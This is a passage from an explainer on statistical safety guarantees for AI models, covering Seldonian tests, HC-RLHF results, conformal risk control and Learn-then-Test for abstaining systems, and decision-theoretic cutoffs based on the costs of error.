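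When users can mark each outcome as harmful or harmless, they can limit the frequency of harm. In UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, the user chooses a maximum probability p for the undesirable outcome. If p is 1% and δ is 5%, an exact binomial calculation, which needs no normal approximation, allows at most 29 harmful answers among 4,000 test cases. People can understand this limit without knowing what a point of cost means. But the test counts all harmful answers equally, and someone has to mark all 4,000.

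A user may also set several limits, such as one for privacy and one for help with crime. If a model must pass a separate test for each limit at δ = 5%, the chance of approving a model that breaks either limit is at most 5%, because the model would have to pass the test for the limit it breaks.

### What the error allowance means

δ doesn't limit how often an approved model gives harmful answers, and it isn't the share of approved models that are unsafe either. Suppose developers test 1,000 candidates from different projects, of which 900 are unsafe and 100 are safe. Each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, and each safe one has a 60% chance. On average, 45 unsafe models and 60 safe ones pass, so 45 of the 105 approved models, or 43%, are unsafe. The test still meets its guarantee, because it approves only 5% of the unsafe candidates.

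If 900 of the candidates were safe and 100 were unsafe, the same test would approve 540 safe models and 5 unsafe ones, so less than 1% of the approved models would be unsafe. To judge how far to trust an approval, an operator also needs to know what share of candidates are usually safe.

Lowering δ reduces the unsafe share of approvals, but it also makes the test reject more safe models. Under a normal approximation, setting δ to 1% in the first example would let about 9 unsafe models and 33 safe ones pass. The unsafe share of approvals would fall from 43% to 21%, but the number of safe models approved would fall by almost half.

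For most unsafe models the chance of approval is well below δ. With 400 test cases, a standard deviation of 2 and δ = 5%, the chances are approximately:

| True average cost | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 5% |
| −0.10 | 26% |
| −0.30 | 91% |

A model exactly at the limit is acceptable but passes only 5% of the time, and a model just above the limit passes almost as often. Few approved models are therefore likely to be far above the limit, unless the normal approximation fails.

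### When no model passes

A result of "No Solution Found" doesn't by itself show its cause. The candidate may be over the limit, or it may be safe but tested on too few cases to show it. UMass Amherst points out that users can also ask for something impossible, because some common definitions of fairness conflict with each other.

More test data can settle the second case. If a model's true average cost is −0.30 and the standard deviation is 2, developers need about 275 test examples for an 80% chance of approval at δ = 5%. If the true average is −0.03, they need about 27,500, because a margin one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many examples.

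Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework works best where people already have a way to make the decision. A patient can keep using the current insulin settings if the algorithm finds nothing better. Without an earlier system, developers need to decide what to do if the algorithm finds no solution. Thomas and colleagues also expect designers to keep "No Solution Found" results as rare as they can.

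Developers will often be tempted to change the model and test it again. If they reuse the same held-out data, they learn which changes make the model pass, and the data no longer provide an independent check. Using new data each time avoids this problem, but each further test still adds to the risk that an unsafe model passes by chance.

If the developers fix ten candidates in advance, they can split a total δ of 5% evenly and test each at 0.5%. With 400 cases and a standard deviation of 2, the cutoff falls from −0.165 to −0.26, so a model with an observed average of −0.30 still passes. With 1,000 candidates, the cutoff falls to −0.39 and the same model fails.

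*SNPL* (2025) describes this loss of statistical power as a serious problem when there are many candidate policies. It also criticizes splitting the data instead, because a policy that looks safe on the first part often fails on the second. It proposes a method for choosing policies using data from an earlier experiment when the differences between the policies are small compared with the noise.

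### Evidence from HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. They asked a larger language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose between the answers. The table shows the results for the two larger models, and the researchers report a similar trend for the smallest.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
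|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, overall on safety prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall on safety prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts. The advantage in helpfulness is so large that it would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the advantage in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, differences at least this large would occur about 6% of the time for LLaMA and 10% for Qwen, according to a sign test that ignores ties.

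The safety test only accepts or rejects a finished model, so any improvement in the answers must come from training. One possible cause is the stricter limit on harm. Another is the training algorithm, because Chittepu and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, while Safe RLHF normally uses proximal policy optimization. A stricter limit on harm would usually reduce helpfulness, so the change of algorithm might explain some of the gain.

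In another experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B with five limits on average cost, using 72,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases. They then checked each model on a large held-out dataset.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The result fits the theory, because Safe RLHF targets the limit itself and HC-RLHF targets a value below it. But the researchers tried each limit only once and acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

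They tested the guarantee directly with the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, in 30 trials with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. Each trial used 1,000 training cases drawn with replacement from their data, and none returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. A method that failed 9.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of no failures in 30 trials. But the trials all drew on the same original data, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker.

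All 30 candidate models passed the safety test, and all were safe, so approving them without the test would also have produced no failures. The experiment supports the claim that training under the stricter limit produces models with a low average cost, as measured by the cost model, but it provides no evidence about whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

Researchers could check the test's error rate by running it on models whose average cost, already measured on a very large dataset, is slightly above the limit. At δ = 10%, the test should approve no more than about 3 in 30 of these models on average. Researchers could also include models that rarely give answers with very high cost, because Student's bound is least reliable for them.

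## Acceptable as an error rate held down by a calibrated score threshold

Developers can use a safety test to approve or reject a whole model. They can also let a model act only when it is likely to be right. To do this, they choose one threshold for a score, such as the model's confidence in its answer, without changing the trained model. If the score reaches the threshold, the system answers. Otherwise, it abstains or asks a person.

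Suppose the van has learned its owner's preferences and gives each choice of road a confidence between 0 and 1. The developers set aside from training 199 junctions at which the owner has named the right road. For each possible confidence threshold, they count how often the van would have chosen the wrong road without asking.

Unlike the Bayesian bounds, this approach needs no model of how people choose. A poor model of the owner makes the confidence scores less useful, so the van has to ask more often, but the limit on errors still holds. But the approach treats the owner's answers as correct, so any mistakes in them affect the threshold.

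### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict threshold at which:

(n / (n + 1)) × observed average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ τ

Here n is the number of held-out cases and B is the largest possible loss. For the van, the loss is 1 if it takes the wrong road without asking and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With 199 junctions and k errors, the left side is (k + 1) / 200. If τ is 5%, the rule allows up to 9 errors.

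The extra term counts the next junction as an error before its outcome is known. If the developers already knew the right road there, they could choose a threshold with an average loss of at most 5% over all 200 junctions. The next junction is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its expected loss would be at most 5%. The developers don't know its loss, so they assume the worst, which can only make the threshold stricter. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most 5%.

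The proof requires exchangeable cases, meaning every order of the 200 junctions is equally likely. This fails if the van moves to a different city after calibration. The loss must also never increase as the threshold tightens, which holds here because asking has a loss of 0. The strictest setting must meet the limit, and it does because the van then always asks. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) relies on the same conditions and describes a way to improve any valid rule of this kind.

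If the loss can rise as the threshold tightens, the rule may fail completely. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case where the expected loss is almost B, whatever limit the user chose. One remedy is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can make the threshold much too strict. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases its guarantee on how stable the rule is when one case is added to or removed from the data. A loss that never rises makes the rule perfectly stable in the sense the proof needs, but the rule may also be stable enough with other losses to give a useful guarantee.

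### A guarantee for one set of held-out data

Conformal risk control limits the average error rate over possible sets of held-out cases, so the rate from any one set may exceed the limit. For the van's 199 junctions, if the scores have no ties and the van makes many errors when it never asks, the chosen threshold has a 46% chance of a true error rate above 5% and about a 5% chance of one above 7.8%.

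Experiments show the same variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the rule to keep an image model from missing more than 10% of each intestinal polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of the variation came from the limited number of test images.

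*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the held-out data, the true error rate at the chosen threshold is at most τ. If the developers fix a single threshold in advance, they can use the same binomial calculation as for the van's bad runs. With 199 junctions and both τ and δ at 5%, this calculation allows up to 4 errors.

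Developers usually want to compare many thresholds. If they divided δ equally among 20 of them, each could have only 2 errors and still pass. A better method is to fix the order of the tests before looking at the data, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest. They then test each threshold at the full δ and stop at the first failure. They can approve an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The proof doesn't require the loss to fall as the threshold tightens. A bad order only makes the search more likely to stop early.

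The two guarantees also need different amounts of data. The table shows the smallest number of held-out cases that can support each limit if the system makes no errors on them.

| Limit on the error rate | Average guarantee | High-probability guarantee, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

### Errors among the answers given

So far, the error rate has covered all junctions, including those where the van asks. If the van chose for itself at only 10% of junctions, half of those choices could be wrong and the error rate over all junctions would still be 5%. People who rely on a system's answers usually care about the error rate among those answers.

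That rate can rise as the threshold tightens. Suppose the van chooses for itself at 100 junctions and is wrong at 5 of them. A stricter threshold might remove 50 correct choices and none of the wrong ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 10%. The proof of conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that Learn-then-Test can still be used by counting only the answered cases at each threshold.

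The choice of guarantee greatly affects how often the van must ask. In this example, τ and δ are both 5%, and the developers test the thresholds from top to bottom.

| Threshold | Answered, out of 199 | Errors | Average guarantee, all cases | High probability, all cases | High probability, answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
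| 0.80 | 140 | 4 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 0.70 | 170 | 9 | Passes | Fails | Not tested |
| 0.60 | 199 | 16 | Fails | Not tested | Not tested |

The van can choose for itself at 170 junctions under the average guarantee, 140 under the high-probability guarantee for all cases, and 100 under the high-probability guarantee for answered cases.

In the last column, if the first threshold left only 40 answered cases, it would fail even with no errors, and the search would end with nothing approved. Developers can avoid this by starting at the first threshold with at least 59 answered cases. The guarantee still holds if they choose that starting point without looking at which answers were wrong, using only the number of answers.

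### A model judge that can abstain

Developers often use a language model as a judge to predict which of two responses people would prefer, because collecting human judgements is slow and expensive. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let the judge answer only when they can guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. For a target of 85% agreement, the limit on disagreement is τ = 15%. They set the score threshold by testing candidates from strictest to loosest, and they count errors only among the cases the judge answers.

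The judge needs a confidence score that separates likely agreement with people from likely disagreement. The obvious candidate, the probability that the judge assigns to its own answer, was much too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points.

Jung and colleagues instead simulate several annotators. They show the judge a few examples of one person's preferences, ask it to predict that person's choice, and repeat this with examples from other people. The confidence score is the average probability of the most popular choice, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. With five simulated annotators, the gap fell to 9.5 points. A poor confidence measure would leave more cases unanswered, but the guarantee would still hold.

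To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange three judges in a sequence. Mistral-7B goes first, GPT-3.5 Turbo takes the cases it declines, and GPT-4 Turbo takes the cases both decline. They calibrate each judge on the held-out cases that the earlier judges declined, using a third of δ each time. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so if each is within the limit, the overall rate is too.

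The method was tested on three datasets, with δ = 10% and about 400 to 500 calibration cases. Each test was repeated with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Cases answered | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat Arena (conversations with chatbots) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (a benchmark for model judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

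The method met the target in slightly more than the promised 90% of splits. GPT-4 Turbo never met any of these targets when it had to answer every case. When Jung and colleagues chose GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement, with no allowance for chance, it met the target in only 48% to 57% of splits. The average guarantee would give the van's developers about the same odds, a 54% chance that the true error rate is within the limit.

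Higher targets left many more cases unanswered. In another test on Chat Arena, the calibration cases came from one group of chatbots and the test cases from another. At a target of 70%, the judges answered every case. At 80% they answered 72% of cases, and at 90% they answered 32%. They still met each target in more than 90% of splits.

The cases the judges declined to answer were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements for each of 600 Chat Arena examples. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on the cases the judges answered, compared with 82% on those they declined. Abstaining on disputed cases seems sensible, but training a reward model only on the answered cases would give it less data about the preferences on which people differ.

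The meaning of agreement also differs between datasets. In the TL;DR data, it means agreement with the majority, so a person with unusual preferences might disagree with the judges far more than 10% of the time. Chat Arena and Auto-J have only one human judgement for each case. In all three datasets, preferring a dangerous answer counts the same as preferring a slightly clumsy sentence. The guarantee also covers only the judges' labels. A policy trained on those labels may produce responses unlike the calibration cases, and the guarantee doesn't limit how harmful those responses are.

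### Passing difficult choices to a guardian

When the system is unsure, it can pass the choice to a more cautious model or a person. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, combine a primary model, which might aim to be helpful, with a guardian that aims to be safe:

1. The primary model scores every option.
2. The system keeps each option whose score is within a margin, λ, of the highest.
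3. If only one option remains, the system uses it.
4. Otherwise, the guardian chooses from the options that remain.

The loss is the guardian's highest score among all the options minus its highest score among those that remain. Suppose the primary model scores three answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the guardian scores them 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. With a margin of 0.05, only the first answer remains, so the system uses it and the loss is 0.8. With a margin of 0.2, the first two remain, the guardian picks the second, and the loss is 0.3. With a margin of 0.5, all three remain and the loss is 0. A wider margin never increases the loss, so Overman and Bayati can set the margin λ with conformal risk control.

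The first test used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The primary model, GPT-4.1 nano, is cheap and answered 56% of the questions correctly. The guardian, GPT-4.1, answered 83% correctly. With the loss of accuracy limited to 10 percentage points, the combined system answered 77% correctly. It consulted the guardian on 62% of questions and cost about a third less than using the guardian for everything. For most limits, it was also more accurate than a random mixture of the two models at the same cost. The exception was the loosest limit, 25 points, where it was about 1 point less accurate.

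The second test used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which human annotators had judged answers for helpfulness and safety and rated the severity of each answer's harm from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati selected 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful answer was also the more harmful one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the guardian was a rule that picked the answer with the lower severity. They measured harm as the chosen answer's severity minus the safer answer's. Over 30 trials, the average harm stayed below every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.6, and on average the system chose the more helpful answer more often than a random mixture with the same level of harm.

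The guardian in this test used existing severity ratings from people. For a new prompt, a person or another model would have to judge the answers. Overman and Bayati define the guardian's score as 1 for the safer answer and 0 for the other, so the formula limits how often the safer answer is missing. The severity gap can be as large as 3, so limiting that rate to 0.1 guarantees only that the average gap is at most 0.3, although the results were better than that.

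Measuring loss against the guardian can also hide harm. If the two answers have severities of 2 and 3, choosing the first gives zero loss even though that answer is harmful. A limit on the severity of the chosen answer would count that harm, but the system could meet that limit only if it had a safe option, such as refusing to answer.

Overman and Bayati describe their guarantee as a limit on the long-run frequency of undesirable events. But a company that calibrates once and keeps the same λ could have a long-run rate above that limit. It would need a high-probability guarantee, such as the one Learn-then-Test provides, to limit the rate for its own λ.

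### When strict limits leave few answers

Some limits are impossible to meet without abstaining often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum. Let μ be the average loss if the model answers everything, and M the largest possible loss. If the model answers a share p of cases within the limit, the average loss on those is at most τ and the average loss on the rest is at most M. Therefore:

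μ ≤ τ × p + M × (1 − p)

share left unanswered ≥ (μ − τ) / (M − τ)

If a model is wrong 24% of the time and the limit on errors among answered cases is 10%, it must leave at least (0.24 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of cases unanswered. Only a more accurate model or a looser limit can reduce this minimum, not more calibration data or a better statistical test.

GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people on 21.5% of Chat Arena cases, so it must decline at least 7.6% of all cases to keep disagreement on the rest to 15%. Reaching that minimum requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In the test by Jung and colleagues that made no allowance for chance, the model declined 39%, so most of the unanswered cases were due to imperfect confidence scores.

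Kotte tested language models on extracting names and data from text, answering questions, and classifying inputs. These tasks have known correct answers, so the results don't directly concern human preferences. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it is closer to Learn-then-Test because it limits the error rate among answered cases with probability 1 − δ.

The experiments covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality approved a threshold in 51 of them. The most successful test approved 80, or 11%. It works like a series of bets that the error rate is below the limit. An imaginary stake grows when losses are low and shrinks when they are high, and a threshold passes if the stake grows tenfold. If the true error rate is above the limit, the chance of this is at most δ, set here to 10%.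 None of the approved thresholds had an error rate above its limit on the test data. In five runs with different splits, 1 of the 409 thresholds approved by the betting test had an error rate above its limit.

The failures were mostly on the harder tasks. The models could answer everything in a data-extraction task with an average loss of 3%, but no test approved a threshold for a set of questions they got wrong 80% of the time, even at a limit of 20%. So a guarantee may be hardest to get on the tasks where people most need one. These results come from a single-author preprint, but the formula for the minimum follows from simple arithmetic.

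Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, found a similar pattern for typed decisions, in which a model chooses from a fixed list of options. These are not human preferences either. The model answers immediately if its confidence passes a Learn-then-Test threshold, and otherwise it reasons at length first. With δ = 5%, the model Qwen3.5-27B gave these results on 8,359 test decisions:

| Limit on the error rate | Decisions answered immediately | Error rate of those answers |
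|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | No answers |
| 2% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 38.3% | 9.9% |

With the limit set at 10%, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, had an error rate of 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 9.5% to 11.7%, so the model's true error rate may have been within the limit.

Limits that hold separately for each group need even more data. To keep errors from concentrating in one area, the van's developers could choose a separate threshold for each of ten districts, but a 1% limit at δ = 5% would require at least 299 answered junctions in every district. To be 95% confident that all ten thresholds meet the limit, they could test each at δ = 0.5%, which would require at least 528 answered junctions per district.

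Someone or something else must also decide the unanswered cases, and the guarantee does not cover those decisions. When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned at length about every decision, it still got 17% of them wrong. An operator who knows only that the error rate of the immediate answers is within a 5% limit could badly underestimate the error rate of the whole system.

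## Deriving the cutoff from the costs of error, and who sets those costs

The guarantees described so far assume that someone has already chosen a tolerance, which was 5% in most of the examples. That figure is a statistical convention, as is the 95% in Tripathi's thesis. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, instead derives the number from the stakes.

### The cost-ratio cutoff

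Suppose an action gains G if it does no harm and loses L if it does, both measured against not acting. If the probability of harm is p, the average result is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Acting is better than not acting when this is above zero, which means:

p < G / (G + L)

If the loss is 19 times the gain, the cutoff is 1/20, or 5%, and if it is 99 times, the cutoff is 1%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this kind of cutoff for programs that sort cases into two classes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Elkan also warns that people can easily write down costs that make no economic sense, for example by measuring gains and losses from different baselines.

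In the earlier example, the van could take a road that always returned 46 points, or a field that returned 48 when it was clear and −51 when the van hit a sheep. Compared with the road, the field gains 2 points or loses 97, so the cutoff is a 2/99, or about 2%, chance of hitting a sheep. At a 5% chance, crossing the field would return almost 3 points less on average than taking the road.

Both G and L are differences, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the cutoff, and neither does doubling every reward. It therefore doesn't matter that a reward model has no natural zero or scale. But if developers train a reward model and a separate cost model, each has its own scale, and someone still has to decide how many points of reward one point of harm is worth.

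The philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to whoever acts on them. Developers who approve a policy don't have that option, because approving it is an action.

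The cost ratio sets a cutoff for the probability that a particular model is unsafe. The error allowance, δ, doesn't measure that probability, so the ratio doesn't directly give δ. To see the difference, suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate models, each safe model gains 1 point in use and each unsafe one loses 19.

| Candidates | δ | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Total result |
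|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safe, 900 unsafe | 5% | 60 | 45 | −795 |
| 100 safe, 900 unsafe | 1% | 33 | 9 | −138 |
| 900 safe, 100 unsafe | 5% | 540 | 5 | +445 |
| 900 safe, 100 unsafe | 1% | 297 | 1 | +278 |

When most candidates are unsafe, approving none of them would be better than using either test. When most are safe, the looser test is better, because the stricter one rejects 243 more safe models to keep out 4 more unsafe ones. The stakes are the same in every row, so the right δ also depends on the share of candidates that are safe.

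### Asking a person at a fixed cost

A system can often ask a person instead of deciding alone. Chow added this option to the theory in 1970. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, under his rule the system abstains when the expected loss from answering is higher than the fixed cost of abstaining.

Suppose the van can ask a farmer whether the field is clear. The farmer is always right, and the delay costs 0.5 points. Driving into the field without asking risks an average loss of 97p, which is more than 0.5 when p is above about 0.5%. Taking the road without asking gives up 2 points whenever the field is clear. That average loss is 2(1 − p), which is more than 0.5 when p is below 75%. The van should therefore:

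- take the field if the chance of a sheep is below 0.5%;
- ask if the chance is between 0.5% and 75%;
- take the road if the chance is above 75%.

If a question cost more than 1.96 points, asking would never be worthwhile, and the single cutoff of 2% would apply again.

Chow's rule applies to each case separately, whereas the calibrated thresholds in the previous section limit an average. Suppose the van has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly at each of 90 junctions and a 40% chance at each of 10 others. Its average error rate is 4.9%, so under a 5% limit it could decide alone at all 100. If a wrong turn is ten times as bad as asking a question, Chow's cutoff is a 10% chance of error, and the van should ask at the 10 difficult junctions. If a wrong turn is a thousand times as bad, it should ask at all of them.

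Chow's rule, however, needs accurate probabilities. In tests by Jung and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence scores were much too high. With scores like those, a calibrated threshold would still meet its risk limit, but a system using Chow's rule would ask far too rarely.

### Learning the cutoff from a person's decisions

People may find it hard to say how many unnecessary treatments are as bad as one missed heart attack, but their decisions can reveal these relative costs. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), study how to infer such costs from decisions. Other researchers had earlier proposed this approach, called inverse decision theory, for medical decisions.

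Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. There are four outcomes, since the doctor may or may not treat and the patient may or may not be having a heart attack. Each outcome has a cost, but Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one number affects the decision:

cutoff = cost of unnecessary treatment / (cost of unnecessary treatment + cost of a missed heart attack)

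Each cost here is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision. A doctor who minimizes the average cost treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at or above the cutoff. If missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the cutoff is 5%.

An observer who knows each patient's risk can narrow down the doctor's cutoff by looking for where the doctor's decisions change. If the doctor sends home a patient with a 4% risk and treats one with a 6% risk, the cutoff lies between the two. Patients with a risk of 0% or 100% don't help locate it, because every sensible doctor would make the same decision about them. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, whom nobody would quarantine. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the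 person making it weighs public health against individual freedom.

Their theorem gives the number of decisions that an observer needs. Suppose the observer wants to estimate the cutoff to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose also that the share of cases whose risk is less than ε above the cutoff is at least D × ε, and likewise below it. Then the following number is enough:

number of decisions ≥ log(2/δ) / (D × ε)

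The estimate can be wrong by more than ε only if no observed case fell within ε of the true cutoff on one of its two sides. The chance of this on a given side is at most e^(−D × ε × number of decisions). The formula sets twice this bound equal to δ to cover both sides.

If risks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, D is 1, and estimating the cutoff to within 1 percentage point with δ = 5% takes 369 decisions. If cases near the cutoff are ten times rarer, it takes 3,689. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better in every case. With the same figures and D = 1, any method that used fewer than 29 decisions would in some cases miss the 1-point target more than 5% of the time. If no decision involves any uncertainty, for some cutoff every method is wrong by at least ε at least half the time, however many decisions it observes.

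For severe harms, a small error in the cutoff can mean a large error in the costs. A cutoff estimated at 5%, give or take 1 point, means the person treats the harm as 16 to 24 times as bad as the lost benefit. If the estimate is 1%, give or take 1 point, the ratio could be anything above 49. Narrowing it to between 90 and 110 requires estimating the cutoff to within 0.1 points, which takes 3,689 decisions even when D is 1. Most people also avoid situations where they might do severe harm, so there may be few such decisions to observe.

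The method can handle some kinds of human error. For example, a doctor in a hurry may consider only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, with risks based on those two measures. An observer who doesn't know what the doctor ignores can still find the cutoff under further assumptions, but halving ε may then require about four times as many decisions. Brown and Niekum's model treats mistakes as random, so it would not represent a doctor who always overlooks the same test result.

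Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the observer must know the true probability of each outcome and that the person must minimize the average cost. Suppose a driver's cutoff for crossing a field is a 2% risk of collision, but the driver thinks fields are half as risky as they are. The driver will cross fields with a true risk of up to 4%. An observer would conclude that the driver considers a collision 24 times as bad as the detour, when the real figure is 49.

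### Fixed limits and free information

A limit on the probability of harm can produce strange results when new information arrives if the limit isn't derived from the costs of error. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a system can take either a risky action, which gains 10 points and has a 4% chance of causing harm, or a safe action, which gains 1 point. These gains don't include the cost of any harm. The system takes the risky action every time, for an average gain of 10 points.

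Now suppose a free test divides the cases into two equal groups, one with an 8% chance of harm and the other with none. The limit forbids the risky action in the first group, so the average gain falls to (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5, even though the operator has better information.

This cannot happen in standard decision theory. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives the usual reason that someone who can ignore information is never worse off for having it. The paper studies people who know only a range of probabilities and cautiously judge each option by its lowest expected result. Free information can make them worse off too, but only if they are not allowed to ignore it. A limit on the updated probability has a similar effect, because the operator can't go back to the original 4%.

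Harm also fell, from 4% of cases to none. The test lowers the average gain by 4.5 points and prevents 0.04 harms per case, so the operator gives up 112.5 points for each harm avoided. This is worthwhile only if a harm is worse than losing 112.5 points. The table shows the average result after counting each harm as points lost.

| Cost of one harm | 5% limit, no test | 5% limit, with test | Cost-ratio rule, no test | Cost-ratio rule, with test |
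|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 150 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 300 | −2 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The test never makes the result worse under the cost-ratio rule, and under the fixed limit it does so only when a harm costs less than 112.5 points. The risky action gains 9 points more than the safe one, so 5% is the right cutoff when a harm costs 9 / 0.05 = 180 points. If an operator chose the 5% limit because a harm costs that much, the test would raise the average result from 2.8 to 5.5. The objection is therefore strongest against a limit chosen by convention or one much stricter than the costs justify.

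Another reply is to apply the limit to the average risk over all cases. The risky action then remains acceptable in both groups, because its average risk is still 4%, and the gain stays at 10. But suppose a better test identifies exactly which 4% of cases will end in harm. An average limit of 5% would still allow the risky action in those cases, and a system that maximized its gain would take it even though harm was certain. A limit on each case would forbid the action there, and the average gain would fall only from 10 to 9.64.

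Researchers have argued about this problem since the 1970s. Charnes and Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, which finds the best plan that keeps the probability of some failure below a limit. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gave an example in which information from a sample had a negative value and perfect information had an even lower one. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper replied that Blau had hinted at his wider objections to the method without developing them.

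Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, sided with Blau. They compared chance constraints with a method that includes the cost of correcting a failure after it happens, and concluded that chance constraints were "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They also found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with enough care.

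In 1985 Jagannathan tried to fix the approach by adding a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is, and the value of information then behaved normally. But LaValle's *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* (1987) pointed out that the new problem was not equivalent to the original, so Blau's example still held. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within the method.

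The example of the free test also shows that a limit breaks the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Let A be the safe action, B the risky action with an 8% chance of harm, and C the risky action with a 0% chance. The limit forbids B, so A is better than B. But a coin toss between B and C has a 4% chance of harm, which the limit allows, and it gains 10, while a coin toss between A and C gains only 5.5 on average. The preference therefore reverses.

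### Losses without an agreed price

The cost-ratio rule avoids this problem only if someone can supply the costs. Suppose people agree that an injury from the hospital robot is worse than a slow lift, but their estimates range from 100 to 10,000 times as bad. The cutoff then ranges from 1% to 0.01%, so the formula shifts the disagreement from the cutoff to the costs without resolving it.

A limit of 0.1% is the right cutoff only if an injury is 999 times as bad as a slow lift, so justifying the limit still requires comparing the two. But people who would never agree on that ratio may still agree on the limit, and an inspector can test whether it is met without asking the hospital how bad an injury is. The test may need a lot of data. With δ = 5%, a limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995 runs without an injury, and a limit of 0.01% requires almost 30,000.

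Climate economists face a similar choice. They can price future damage and weigh it against the cost of cutting emissions, or set a temperature target and find the cheapest way to meet it. *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), an announcement from the FNK research group at the University of Hamburg, describes a framework by Avakumović and Blanz that treats quantified damage and precautionary targets as separate categories instead of merging them into a single estimate or target.

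A related approach keeps the target but converts it into a penalty for risk. Planners set the penalty so that the best plan under present knowledge just meets the target, and they keep this penalty when new information arrives. In the free-test example, the operator would convert the 5% limit into a penalty of 180 points per harm and keep it even if the gains from the two actions changed. This makes the penalty explicit, so people who dislike it can object.

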